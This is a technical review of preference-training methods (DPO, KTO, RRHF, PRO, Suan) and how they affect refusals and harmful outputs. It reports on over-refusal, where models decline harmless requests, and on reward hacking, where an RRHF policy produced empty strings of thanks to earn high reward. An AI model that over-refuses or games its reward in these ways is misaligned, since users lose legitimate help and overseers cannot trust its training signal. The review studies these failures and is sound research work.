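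Suppose R and H are the only two responses, 60% of labellers prefer R, and the reference model favours H by 5 to 2. With a β of 1, DPO's best policy multiplies the odds of R against H by 1.5, so H still has a probability of 62.5%. KTO's updates would continue to favour R until it became more likely than H.

DPO fails like this much less often at the usual β of 0.1, where it multiplies R's odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and gives R 96% of the probability. With the same reference model, the minority's choice would win only if the majority were smaller than 52.3%. DPO can still fail when the reference model almost never produces the response most labellers prefer. If R came from another company's model and had a starting probability of one in a million, against 0.5 for H, DPO could favour H even if 78% of labellers preferred R.

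The theorem exaggerates the contrast between DPO and KTO by comparing DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's updates. DPO's updates also favour the majority at first, but they stop once the change in odds matches the labels. KTO's updates get weaker but never change direction, so in the theorem's setting a 51% majority eventually has the same effect as a 99% majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that this conflicts with many theories of fairness. It can also be dangerous when training for harmlessness, because the minority may be the people who recognise the harm.

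For ordinary preference data, "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" suggests that DPO will do better when the data contain little noise and few contradictions, and that KTO will do better otherwise.

### Giving harmful examples more weight

The weights determine how large a minority KTO will override. Suppose many people label the same response. Each "undesirable" label pushes its probability down in proportion to λ_U, and each "desirable" label pushes it up in proportion to λ_D. Apart from the effect of other examples, the response becomes less likely if the share of people who call it undesirable exceeds λ_D / (λ_D + λ_U).

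With equal weights, KTO makes a response less likely when more than 50% of labellers call it bad. If λ_U is three times λ_D, the threshold falls to 25%. The 4:3 weighting that Ethayarajh and colleagues found best on some datasets favours good examples, so on balanced data the threshold rises to 57%. KTO works best on most benchmarks when good examples count for more, even though it is based on a theory that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this is because benchmarks mainly reward good outputs. For preventing toxicity, they say, it may be better to make bad examples count for more, by setting λ_U × n_U larger than λ_D × n_D.

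*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues for that emphasis on the grounds that an "undesirable" label decisively rules out a region of possible responses, while a "desirable" label only weakly indicates one good point among countless others. But a KTO update on H lowers the probability of H and similar responses without determining which other responses become more likely. The size of the region that one label rules out depends on how the model generalises.

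No published study appears to have tested how giving undesirable examples more weight affects toxicity in text. Ethayarajh and colleagues did measure how it affects other abilities. On balanced data, giving undesirable examples a third more weight lowered the reasoning score from 52.6 to 50.6. Giving them twice the weight lowered it to 30.5 and lowered the maths score from 53.5 to 47.0. A developer who wants the extra caution would therefore have to check the model's other abilities.

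The closest safety experiment concerns images. *GuardPaint* (2026) trained a model to repaint unsafe parts of a picture, giving safe examples a weight of 1, nudity 5 and violence 12. Later training batches were half safe examples, a quarter nudity and a quarter violence. With that mix, the unsafe examples would have 8.5 times the total weight of the safe ones.

KTO failed in several ways. In the first version, the model filled the unsafe area with plain blue. Later versions smeared the image, and in some runs the values for safe and unsafe examples both stayed near 0.5 for the first 500 steps. The researchers mainly blamed random variation in their reward measure, which was about ten times as large as the difference they wanted the model to learn. They switched to BCO, kept the same weights, and changed the reward measure and the penalties that kept the rest of the image intact. They eventually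 got a model that painted clothing over nudity, so the weights probably did not cause KTO's failure. But the researchers did not compare them with equal weights, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they helped.

A large λ_U also gives false reports more weight. For a log of 100,000 acceptable responses and 1,000 harmful ones, with λ_D at 1, the standard recommendation puts λ_U between 67 and 100, and the reverse emphasis would put it above 100. At 100, one report offsets a hundred approvals, so if users wrongly report more than about 1% of good answers about medication, training will make such answers less likely, which can lead directly to over-refusal.

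### Training on harmful responses alone

Developers may have only harmful responses to their red-team prompts, since an unsafe model can easily produce them. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, tested KTO in this situation. They labelled 1,000 responses that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as harmful undesirable, and used 20,000 answers to ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset as desirable examples. The data contained no safe response to a harmful request. They tuned KTO's weights as its designers advise, which for these numbers would make λ_U about 13 to 20 times λ_D.

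They compared KTO with two penalties added to ordinary SFT on the Alpaca answers. One directly lowers the probability of the harmful text. The other pushes the model's predictions away from words with similar meanings. On 518 harmful prompts, both penalties reduced the share of flagged responses to nearly zero for all four models they tried, while KTO made none of them safer. The missing safe responses cannot fully explain KTO's failure, because the penalties worked without them.

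The starting model is a more likely cause. Lu and colleagues applied KTO to models that had only learned to predict text, and used those same models as the reference. KTO also produced the worst answers to ordinary instructions. The smallest Llama model beat an older OpenAI model in 35.5% of comparisons after KTO, compared with 56.1% after SFT. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the weak reference model, since KTO only has to improve on it.

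*Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, supports this explanation. When the researchers applied KTO without SFT, the KL divergence jumped and the rewards on unsafe examples fell. After SFT, KTO made the model meaningfully safer. Training then progressed faster on unsafe prompts alone than on a mix of safe and unsafe prompts, probably because the model did not have to learn both when to answer and when to refuse.

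*GuardPaint* suggests that SFT helps because training a model away from bad outputs does not show it which outputs are acceptable, so it needs some examples of those first. This conflicts with Ethayarajh and colleagues' report that KTO needed no SFT for Llama models with 13 or 30 billion parameters. But they trained on responses that people had preferred and dispreferred, and they judged overall quality. A developer who has only harmful responses to dangerous prompts has less reason to skip SFT.

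Leaving refusals out of the data does not prevent over-refusal either. As the two penalties made the models safer, the models also refused more harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Models trained on explicit refusals showed the same trade-off.

### Later variants: humanline KTO and PKTO

KTO leaves out prospect theory's account of how people misjudge probabilities. In a later paper, *Humanline*, Liu and colleagues restore it, assuming that people misjudge the probabilities of text much as they misjudge those of gambles. Their method changes how far the policy can move by regularly replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and ignoring tokens whose probability has changed too much since that copy was made.

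On instruction-following, models trained with online versions of DPO, KTO and another method won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as models trained offline. The humanline versions closed this gap with offline data, provided that the responses were already fairly probable under the reference model. Liu and colleagues tested instruction-following and maths, but not safety. Replacing the reference model changes what KTO's reference point measures. A harmful response can count as a loss because it is rarer than it was a few steps ago, even if it is more common than it was before training.

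Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, propose proximal KTO, or PKTO, which adds PPO's clipping. At the start of each batch, the training program saves a copy of the policy. It then takes up to three steps on the batch, and computes PPO's probability ratio ρ for each response relative to that copy. With r̂ for the implicit reward including β, the margin for a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l is:

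margin = λ_D × ρ_w × (r̂_w − z₀) + λ_U × ρ_l × (z₀ − r̂_l)

The paper has a minus sign before the second term, which must be a mistake, since it would reward making the dispreferred response more likely. The program also computes the margin with both ratios clipped to between 0.85 and 1.15, and puts the smaller of the two margins into DPO's logistic loss. A separate penalty limits the total distance from the reference model.

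PKTO did reduce drift. When GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, was trained on HH, its average divergence per token was 0.41 with PKTO, 1.13 with DPO and 2.76 with KTO. In the main comparison, the model ranked 63% of HH test pairs correctly with PKTO and 59% with KTO. But the test set had only 100 pairs, so the difference is four pairs, and the training set had only 400. On UltraFeedback, the largest model in the study, with 1 billion parameters, ranked 47% of pairs correctly with PKTO and 34% with KTO, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

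PKTO also lacks KTO's main advantage for safety work, because its loss needs a preferred and a dispreferred response to the same prompt. With equal weights, the reference point cancels out of the margin at the start of each batch, leaving the same margin as DPO. The experiments tested only whether the policy's implicit rewards ranked pairs correctly, and a policy can pass that test while still giving harmful answers.

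## RRHF: putting several responses in order

While KTO learns from single responses, RRHF learns from a set of responses to the same prompt, ranked from best to worst. Yuan and colleagues introduced RRHF in 2023 as an alternative to PPO that uses less memory. PPO usually keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the network that estimates average rewards. RRHF needs one or two, and adds about 30 lines to ordinary SFT code.

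### Two loss terms

Developers first collect several responses to each prompt. These can come from the model itself, other models or people, and bad responses are useful too. People or a reward model then rank them. RRHF uses only the order, so if H (the lock-picking instructions) comes last, it doesn't matter whether its reward is −1 or −100.

The policy's score for a candidate yᵢ is its average log probability per token, where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens:

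pᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x) / |yᵢ|

The ranking loss penalises every pair in which the worse response has the higher score:

ranking loss = Σ max(0, pᵢ − pⱼ), over all pairs in which yᵢ ranks below yⱼ

If a pair is already in the right order, pᵢ − pⱼ is negative and the pair adds nothing to the loss, so it doesn't affect the update. In DPO, by contrast, the weight of a correctly ranked pair shrinks but never reaches zero.

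The fine-tuning loss is ordinary SFT on the top-ranked candidate:

fine-tuning loss = −log π(y_best | x)

RRHF minimises the sum of the two. Yuan and colleagues tried multiplying the ranking loss by 10 and by 100, but got worse results.

Neither term contains a reference model or a KL penalty. Yuan and colleagues argue that PPO needs the penalty because its policy keeps generating new samples, whereas RRHF usually collects its candidates before training. A fixed set of candidates keeps training from rewarding strange new text that scores highly, but nothing in the loss limits how far the policy moves on other prompts.

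### The lock example

Suppose R (the refusal with reasons) has 40 tokens, S (the curt refusal) has 8 and H has 60, and the labellers rank them in that order.

| Response | Tokens | Probability | Log probability | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40 | 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.040 |
| S | 8 | 0.3 | −1.204 | −0.150 |
| H | 60 | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.012 |

R already outscores S, so that pair adds nothing to the ranking loss. H outscores R by 0.029 and S, the short refusal, by 0.139, which gives a ranking loss of 0.168. More than four-fifths of it comes from H outscoring S.

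The ranking loss raises the log probability of S with a weight of 1/8 and that of R with a weight of 1/40. It lowers the log probability of H with a weight of 1/30, 1/60 from each of the two pairs. The fine-tuning loss raises the log probability of R with a weight of 1, so at this point the policy learns R almost entirely by imitation.

If training changes the policy's probabilities to 0.6 for R, 0.3 for S and 0.1 for H, R outscores H and that pair no longer adds to the ranking loss. H still outscores S, so the ranking loss is 0.112. With S at 0.3, H would have to fall to about 0.0001 for the ranking loss to reach zero.

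The ranking loss would stop lowering H's probability much sooner if S were not among the candidates. If the data contained only R and H, and S stayed at 0.3, the order would become correct when R reached about 0.43. The policy would then still give the instructions 27% of the time. After that, only SFT on R could make H rarer, as a side effect of making R more likely.

### Length normalisation and brief refusals

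Dividing by length corrects a bias against long responses. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, used the same per-token score in a loss like DPO's and also trained a model on total scores, without the division. That model wrote long, repetitive text. In pairs where the preferred response was shorter, it gave that response a lower score per token than the dispreferred one. A brief refusal preferred to a long harmful answer would be such a pair, but the training data were general chat prompts, so the experiment did not test refusals directly.

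But dividing by length can also overcorrect. In a refusal, much of the uncertainty probably lies in the opening words, where the model either declines or starts to answer. A longer response spreads that uncertainty over more tokens, so a response with a probability of 0.3 scores −0.150 if it has 8 tokens and −0.020 if it has 60. In the lock example, S is 60% as likely as H, but its score is far lower because it is short.

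This helps safety when the brief refusal ranks above a harmful answer, because the harmful answer must become very rare before it scores below the refusal. It helps less when the brief refusal ranks below a better one. If R has a probability of 0.2, S could have a probability of 0.72 and still score below R. The ranking loss would then not stop the model from refusing curtly most of the time, even though the labellers preferred R.

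The division also changes how hard training pushes on each token. In the pair of S and H, it pushes 7.5 times as hard on each token of S as on each token of H. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a related effect in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled responses to each prompt. Long wrong answers received a smaller penalty per token, and wrong answers became longer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect in GRPO minor, because the contributions of good and bad samples roughly balance. A policy that RRHF trains on fixed candidates cannot lengthen them, but the choice of candidates still determines how strongly training pushes against each harmful token.

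*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) proposes a different remedy, POET, which cuts both responses in a pair to the length of the shorter one. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on the safer responses in PKU-SafeRLHF and tested it on harmful instructions. The model's safety rate was 45.2% with DPO and 82.1% with DPO plus POET. For Llama 3 8B, the rate rose from 78.3% to 87.3%. They attribute the gain to safe and unsafe responses usually differing early. If the first eight tokens of H carried all its uncertainty, cutting H to those eight tokens would change its RRHF score from −0.012 to −0.087, much closer to that of S.

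### The experiments on HH

Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on three 7-billion-parameter models: LLaMA, trained only to predict text; Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions; and Alpaca after further SFT on HH's preferred responses. For each HH prompt, the starting model generated four responses. The researchers added the two from the dataset, and a public reward model trained on HH ranked all six. The same reward model supplied the rewards for PPO and scored the final models.

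| Starting model | Before | After PPO | After RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca with SFT on HH | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

For comparison, the responses that crowdworkers preferred averaged −1.24, and the ones they rejected averaged −1.48. The RRHF figures in the table come from a search procedure that makes the four samples differ from one another. With ordinary random sampling instead, Alpaca reached −0.96 after RRHF. Sampling four responses from the original Alpaca and keeping the best gave −0.97.

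A policy can score well by exploiting the reward model's errors, so the researchers also had people compare 100 pairs of responses from the Alpaca models. RRHF won 27, tied 48 and lost 25 against PPO. It won 59, tied 30 and lost 11 against the dataset's preferred responses. The comparison with PPO is too small to rule out a modest difference, and pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict only 57.7% of the time. The reviewers also made a single overall judgment of each pair, so the results do not show which model was more harmless.

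The ranking loss helped, since Alpaca scored −1.14 without it and −1.03 with full RRHF in the same test. RRHF also made the policy better at ranking responses it had not written. Its per-token scores ranked 61.75% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 45.13% for the original Alpaca, 46.03% after PPO and 68.49% for the reward model.

A later comparison was less favourable to RRHF. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on HH and scored the results with a reward model not used in training. RRHF scored 0.523, slightly below SFT at 0.532, while DPO scored 0.611 and PPO 0.718. PPO already led with 0.706 before Xu and colleagues added their improvements. When GPT-4 compared RRHF's responses with SFT's, it preferred RRHF's in 29% of comparisons and SFT's in 34%.

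### A best-of-n learner

The quality of the candidates may explain much of the difference between these results. Yuan and colleagues noticed that a model trained with RRHF had an average reward close to that of the best candidate for each training prompt. For Alpaca, the best candidates averaged −0.95 and the trained model −1.02. For LLaMA, the figures were −1.27 and −1.34. They therefore call RRHF a best-of-n learner, after best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest reward. RRHF samples and selects before training, and the trained model then produces responses roughly as good as the best candidates in one attempt.

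Poor candidates can make a model worse. When Yuan and colleagues used only the two HH responses for each prompt, all three models finished at −1.31, close to the −1.28 average of the better responses and below Alpaca's starting score of −1.18. Repeating the procedure with samples from the improved model raised the score of the best candidates to −0.77 in the second round and −0.65 in the third, but the trained model reached only −0.96 and −0.94.

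For safety, the candidates must include at least one good refusal for the model to imitate. If the candidates for the lock question are S, H and V (the vague instructions), RRHF trains the model to refuse curtly, however highly the reward model would have scored R. If all the candidates are harmful, RRHF trains the model to imitate the least harmful one.

In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) measured how adding a third response to the ranking affects RRHF. They trained LLaMA-7B on HH and had a separate reward model score its responses from 0 to 100. With only the two dataset responses, RRHF scored 53.98 on harmlessness prompts. Adding a response from Alpaca made almost no difference (54.18), but adding one from ChatGPT raised the score to 64.63.

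RRHF has an advantage over DPO when a good refusal comes from another model. DPO's loss can become small while the model being trained is still extremely unlikely to produce that refusal. RRHF compares the model's current scores for the responses, so its ranking loss keeps raising the refusal's score until it exceeds the harmful response's score. The fine-tuning loss continues to raise it after that.

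Sampling new candidates during training could remove the limit set by a fixed collection, but Yuan and colleagues found that it also let the model earn a high reward for meaningless text. When they updated the sampling model every 32 steps, Alpaca's reward jumped to 0.34, and it produced friendly but empty strings of thanks and offers of help. Subtracting a small KL penalty from the reward gave more sensible text and a reward of −0.86, which was still better than PPO's. However, the penalty requires a reference model, which RRHF was designed to avoid.

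### One reward for helpfulness and harmlessness

The reward model in these experiments gave one combined score for helpfulness and harmlessness. A sample in the paper shows how a dangerous answer can look like an improvement. A user asks how to whiten clothes, learns that vinegar can bleach them, and mentions Clorox, a brand of bleach, as another option. The RRHF model replies, "You can use Clorox, too," and also suggests baking soda. Vinegar and chlorine bleach release toxic chlorine gas when mixed. The response in the HH dataset warns that Clorox is more toxic than vinegar, though it doesn't mention the danger of mixing them. Yuan and colleagues cite their samples as evidence that the RRHF model gives more detail.

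One sample cannot show how often this happens, but Song and colleagues report separate scores for the two kinds of prompt. The table shows their results from training on the original HH pairs, with helpfulness scores from the base part of the dataset. PRO is their own method.

| Method | Harmlessness prompts | Helpfulness prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.96 | 41.36 | 48.83 |
| RRHF | 53.98 | 48.23 | 52.25 |
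| DPO | 54.43 | 50.13 | 52.75 |
| PRO | 62.96 | 48.51 | 55.35 |

RRHF scored nearly seven points higher than SFT on helpfulness but two points lower on harmlessness. Its overall score was more than three points higher, so a developer who looked only at that score would miss the drop in harmlessness.

Yuan and colleagues also trained a general assistant, Wombat, on rankings from ChatGPT. ChatGPT scored each response from 1 to 5 for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and the researchers added up the scores. H could get 5, 5, 5 and 1, a total of 16, while S might get 2, 3, 5 and 5, a total of 15. RRHF would then fine-tune the model on H, the lock-picking instructions. Wombat outscored Alpaca on 80 general questions, but the researchers warned that it could produce unsafe responses and did not intend it for production use.

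### Later methods that rank responses

*SLiC-HF* (2023), published a month after RRHF, uses a similar ranking loss but adds a margin, so training widens the gap between two responses until the preferred one leads by a set amount. It also uses total log probabilities instead of averages. In a test on summaries, raters preferred a SLiC-HF model with about 700 million parameters to a 6-billion-parameter PPO model 66% of the time. The SLiC-HF model was trained on candidates ranked by a separate 11-billion-parameter model, which again shows the value of choosing candidates well.

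PRO replaces RRHF's separate pairs with a loss over the whole list:

PRO ranking loss = −Σₖ log [exp pₖ / Σᵢ≥ₖ exp pᵢ]

Here the responses are numbered from best to worst, and the outer sum stops before the last one. In the lock example, PRO first compares R with S and H together, and R's share of the total is 0.34. It then compares S with H, and S's share is 0.47. The loss is 1.84, and it continues to adjust the responses' scores somewhat even after their order is correct. Like RRHF, PRO adds SFT on the best response. It can also use the gaps between rewards to apply a smaller penalty when responses have nearly equal rewards.

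Song and colleagues blame RRHF's weaker results on its reliance on pairs, but that can't be the whole explanation. DPO also compares pairs, and it scored slightly higher than PRO overall (59.27 against 58.72) when the third candidate came from Alpaca. In Xu and colleagues' test, PRO scored 0.529, about the same as SFT.

Researchers have kept developing list-based methods. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, extend DPO-style training to rankings of the best few responses. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) gives helpfulness, harmlessness and fluency separate weights that developers can change. Wu, Qian and Liu (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, address rankings that are uncertain because annotators disagree or because responses are nearly tied, as is common when both answers are harmful. *Beyond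 Pairs* (2026) replaces ordered lists with graphs of preferences, but tests them on maths and programming. Even so, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, describe ranked methods as much less explored than pairwise ones. They cite RRHF as earlier work but compare their method with newer ones.

RRHF now serves mainly as a baseline. Meng and colleagues found that it trailed DPO in all four of their set-ups on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-adjusted win rates were 31.3% for RRHF, 40.3% for DPO and 44.7% for SimPO. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (Li and Xu, 2026) lists RRHF at 37.9%, a figure copied from the SimPO paper without rerunning the method.

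Some researchers still train with RRHF. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) applied it to hard arithmetic problems and varied the weight on the ranking loss. A weight of 0.01 improved first-attempt accuracy by 1.1% compared with imitating only the best response, and weights of 0.5 or more made results worse. Yuan and colleagues had found a clearer benefit at a weight of 1, but on chat data and with a reward model as the judge. The benefit of the ranking loss therefore seems to depend heavily on the task and the ranker.

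Length normalisation is used more widely than RRHF, in a form that keeps the reference model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, compared DPO, SimPO and a version of DPO that divides each log ratio by the response's length. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model overall. *Olmo 3* and *Limite 1B* (a technical report from November 2026) use the same loss, with β set to 5. As in ordinary DPO, every response starts with an implicit reward of zero, so the brief refusal has no initial disadvantage. Length still affects the updates, because dividing β by length gives 0.63 per unit of log ratio for an 8-token refusal, 0.1 for a 50-token response and 0.01 for a 500-token answer.

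## When preferring the safer response does not make harm less likely

After preference training, a model may rank the safer of two responses higher and still produce harmful responses more often than before. This can happen because the ranking covers only the responses in the training data, while the rate of harm depends on all the responses the model might write.

The lock example shows that a model can learn to prefer the safer response without becoming less likely to give the harmful one. Suppose DPO trains with a β of 1 on a single pair, in which labellers preferred R (the refusal with reasons) to S (the curt refusal). The pair does not include H, the lock-picking instructions. DPO's loss depends only on how much the odds of R against S have risen. Policies A, B and C below raise those odds equally, so they all reduce the loss by the same amount.

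| Policy | R | S | H | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| A | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.201 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.201 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.201 | 0.77 |

Policy A ranks R above S, both by implicit reward and by probability, but it gives the instructions 80% of the time, up from 50%, and R has become less likely. Policy C almost never gives the instructions. The loss is the same for both policies, so whether training leads to A or C depends on how updates to R and S affect the model's other responses.

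Whether policy A raises or lowers KTO's loss depends on the labels. If both refusals count as desirable, A raises the average loss from 0.50 to 0.76. If developers split the pair, so that S counts as undesirable, A lowers it to 0.37. With the response lengths used earlier, R already outscores S per token, so RRHF's loss is just the fine-tuning loss on R, which rises from 1.61 to 1.90 as R becomes less likely.

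### Likelihood displacement

Preference training can make preferred responses less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They consider it benign if the probability moves to responses about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Earlier explanations for why a preferred response can become less likely during training cited limited model capacity, interactions between many examples or tokens, or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that it can happen without any of these. They trained models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt stated an opinion and asked whether the model agreed, and each answer was a single token. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.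 When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

Displacement was harmless in other cases. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes". Displacement also occurred in models that had not undergone SFT, and with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that trains towards a fixed gap.

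The cause is how a model scores tokens. It turns the text so far into a vector called a hidden embedding and stores another vector for each token in its vocabulary. The larger the inner product of the two, the more likely the token. To favour one token over another, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the other's.

A one-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a single number represents how affirmative each token is, with 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is +1, so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the affirmative direction. For each unit of movement, the score of "Yes" changes by +2, "No" by −2 and "Never" by −3. The model becomes more likely to choose "No" over "Never", as intended, but also more likely to choose "Yes" over either.

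The effect is not inevitable, because real vectors have thousands of dimensions and training also changes the token vectors, which pushes "No" up directly. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the effect is stronger when the vectors of the preferred and dispreferred tokens overlap more, and when the vectors of other likely tokens point in the direction of the preferred vector minus the dispreferred one.

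For longer responses, the similarity of the hidden embeddings matters too. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨h⁺, h⁻⟩ − ‖h⁺‖²

Here h⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the preferred response, h⁻ is the same sum for the dispreferred one, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. A higher score means the model's embeddings of the two responses are more similar, and it predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability.

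The researchers tested this by training models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, chosen at five levels of the score. The probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall.

In high-scoring pairs, the dispreferred response was often longer than the preferred one. A pair in which a brief refusal is preferred to a long harmful answer could therefore score high even though the two responses have opposite meanings. So Razin and colleagues averaged the hidden embeddings instead of summing them when they filtered safety data.

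### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a general-purpose reward model broke ties.

DPO on these pairs had the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The researchers had trained the models only to refuse, so the drop was not a side effect of making them more helpful.

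Both models already refused most of the prompts, so for over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. Training on such a pair resembles training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals did not cause the drop in refusals. Training only on pairs of non-refusals also reduced refusals, which is less surprising because the preferred response in those pairs is itself a non-refusal.

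Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores made refusal rates rise instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again above that. The filter mostly removed pairs whose two responses were of the same type, leaving those with one refusal and one non-refusal. Adding an SFT term on the preferred response also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models also caused no displacement.

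These results complicate the advice to have the reference model write both responses, because a model that already refuses most harmful requests will often write two nearly identical refusals. The Bilibili team and *How I Aligned Your Model* avoided this by pairing a refusal with an unsafe answer from the same model.

Razin and colleagues note that DPO has worked well for general instruction-following, and they do not claim that it always weakens refusals. Their safety experiment covered two fairly small models and one benchmark. It measured refusals but not how harmful the answers that replaced them were.

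### Later evidence, including *Suan*

Later work has confirmed that the probability of preferred responses falls, but has not always found a fall in safety. *Suan*, a paper from September 2026, compares several methods on eight open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers first taught base models to follow instructions, then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF. On Gemma-2, the only model for which the paper shows likelihoods, DPO substantially lowered the probability of preferred responses. Yet the model's rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, the benchmark that Razin and colleagues used, fell from 38.3% to 5.6%.

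Two differences may explain the contrast. The models in *Suan* complied with many harmful requests at the start, and their training pairs appear to have paired safe responses with unsafe ones. As the preferred responses became less likely, the lost probability may therefore have shifted mostly to other refusals. The high rate of over-refusal after DPO fits this explanation.

The method that the paper proposes, also called Suan, has a loss with two parts:

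loss = −log σ(log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) + τ) + β × Σ log cosh(½ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)])

The first part compares the two responses' current probabilities, whereas DPO compares how much they have changed. A positive τ reduces the pressure on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. The sum in the second part covers both responses and grows as either one's probability rises or falls from its starting value. If the preferred response becomes less likely, this part pushes its probability back up.

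The table gives averages over the eight models, calculated from the paper's separate results.

| Method | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench (%) | Harmless prompts refused on OR-Bench (%) | Helpfulness on AlpacaEval (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.3 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| IPO | 29.9 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.1 | 31.7 | 3.9 |
| SafeDPO | 4.3 | 20.6 | 3.2 |
| Suan | 10.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Suan models gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as DPO models, but refused far fewer harmless requests. When a user asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for education, the DPO version of Mistral-12B replied that this was illegal, while the Suan version outlined a cautious procedure.

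The comparison somewhat favours Suan. The researchers tuned its settings partly on AlpacaEval and two of the other test sets, but used default settings for the other methods. They also ran no experiment that separates the effect of preventing displacement from that of training less on pairs the policy already ranks correctly.

Suan's loss does not rule out policy A either. With the paper's settings (τ = 1 and β = 0.1), moving from the reference model to A lowers the loss on the pair R and S from 0.439 to 0.152. The second part of the loss discourages changes to R and S but does not measure H.

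In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) also try to stop preferred responses from becoming less likely. Their loss adds an SFT term on the preferred response and a penalty that keeps the dispreferred response's tokens from becoming extremely improbable. They report better results than DPO on general chat benchmarks but did not test safety.

Displacement may also occur under KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that too high a learning rate lowers the implicit rewards of both desirable and undesirable responses. This matters because they recommend learning rates 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's. Razin and colleagues left KTO for future work, so it is unclear whether displacement under KTO can reduce refusals.

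### Whether RLHF can reach the same policies

Xu and colleagues argue that DPO can find bad policies that PPO cannot. Under their theorem, every policy PPO finds from a preference dataset also minimises DPO's loss, but PPO cannot find some of the policies that minimise DPO's loss.

They prove the second part with a counterexample. The reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third response zero. The only label marks the first response as better than the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability, so a policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the loss. RLHF cannot produce that policy, because its optimal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by some factor, so the third response's probability stays at zero.

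The counterexample depends on that zero. A language model gives every possible response some probability, however small, and Rafailov and colleagues proved that any policy is then the optimal RLHF policy for its own implicit rewards. PPO would converge to policy A if the reward model scored R at −0.29, S at −1.79 and H at 0.47. Those scores fit the label on R and S exactly as well as policy A does. The theorem therefore does not show that RLHF avoids this failure in real language models.

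RLHF does have a practical advantage, because it reaches policy A only if its reward model scores the lock-picking instructions above a good refusal. If the reward model has learned nothing about H and scores it halfway between R and S, PPO converges to policy B, and H becomes slightly less likely. Unlike offline DPO, PPO also samples H during training, so the KL penalty applies whenever H becomes more common.

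Xu and colleagues saw this difference in a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. Both the reward model and DPO overvalued some responses that were missing from the preference data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while the KL penalty helped PPO keep such responses rare. This supports the practical argument, but only on a very small scale.

### When the best RLHF policy prefers the wrong response

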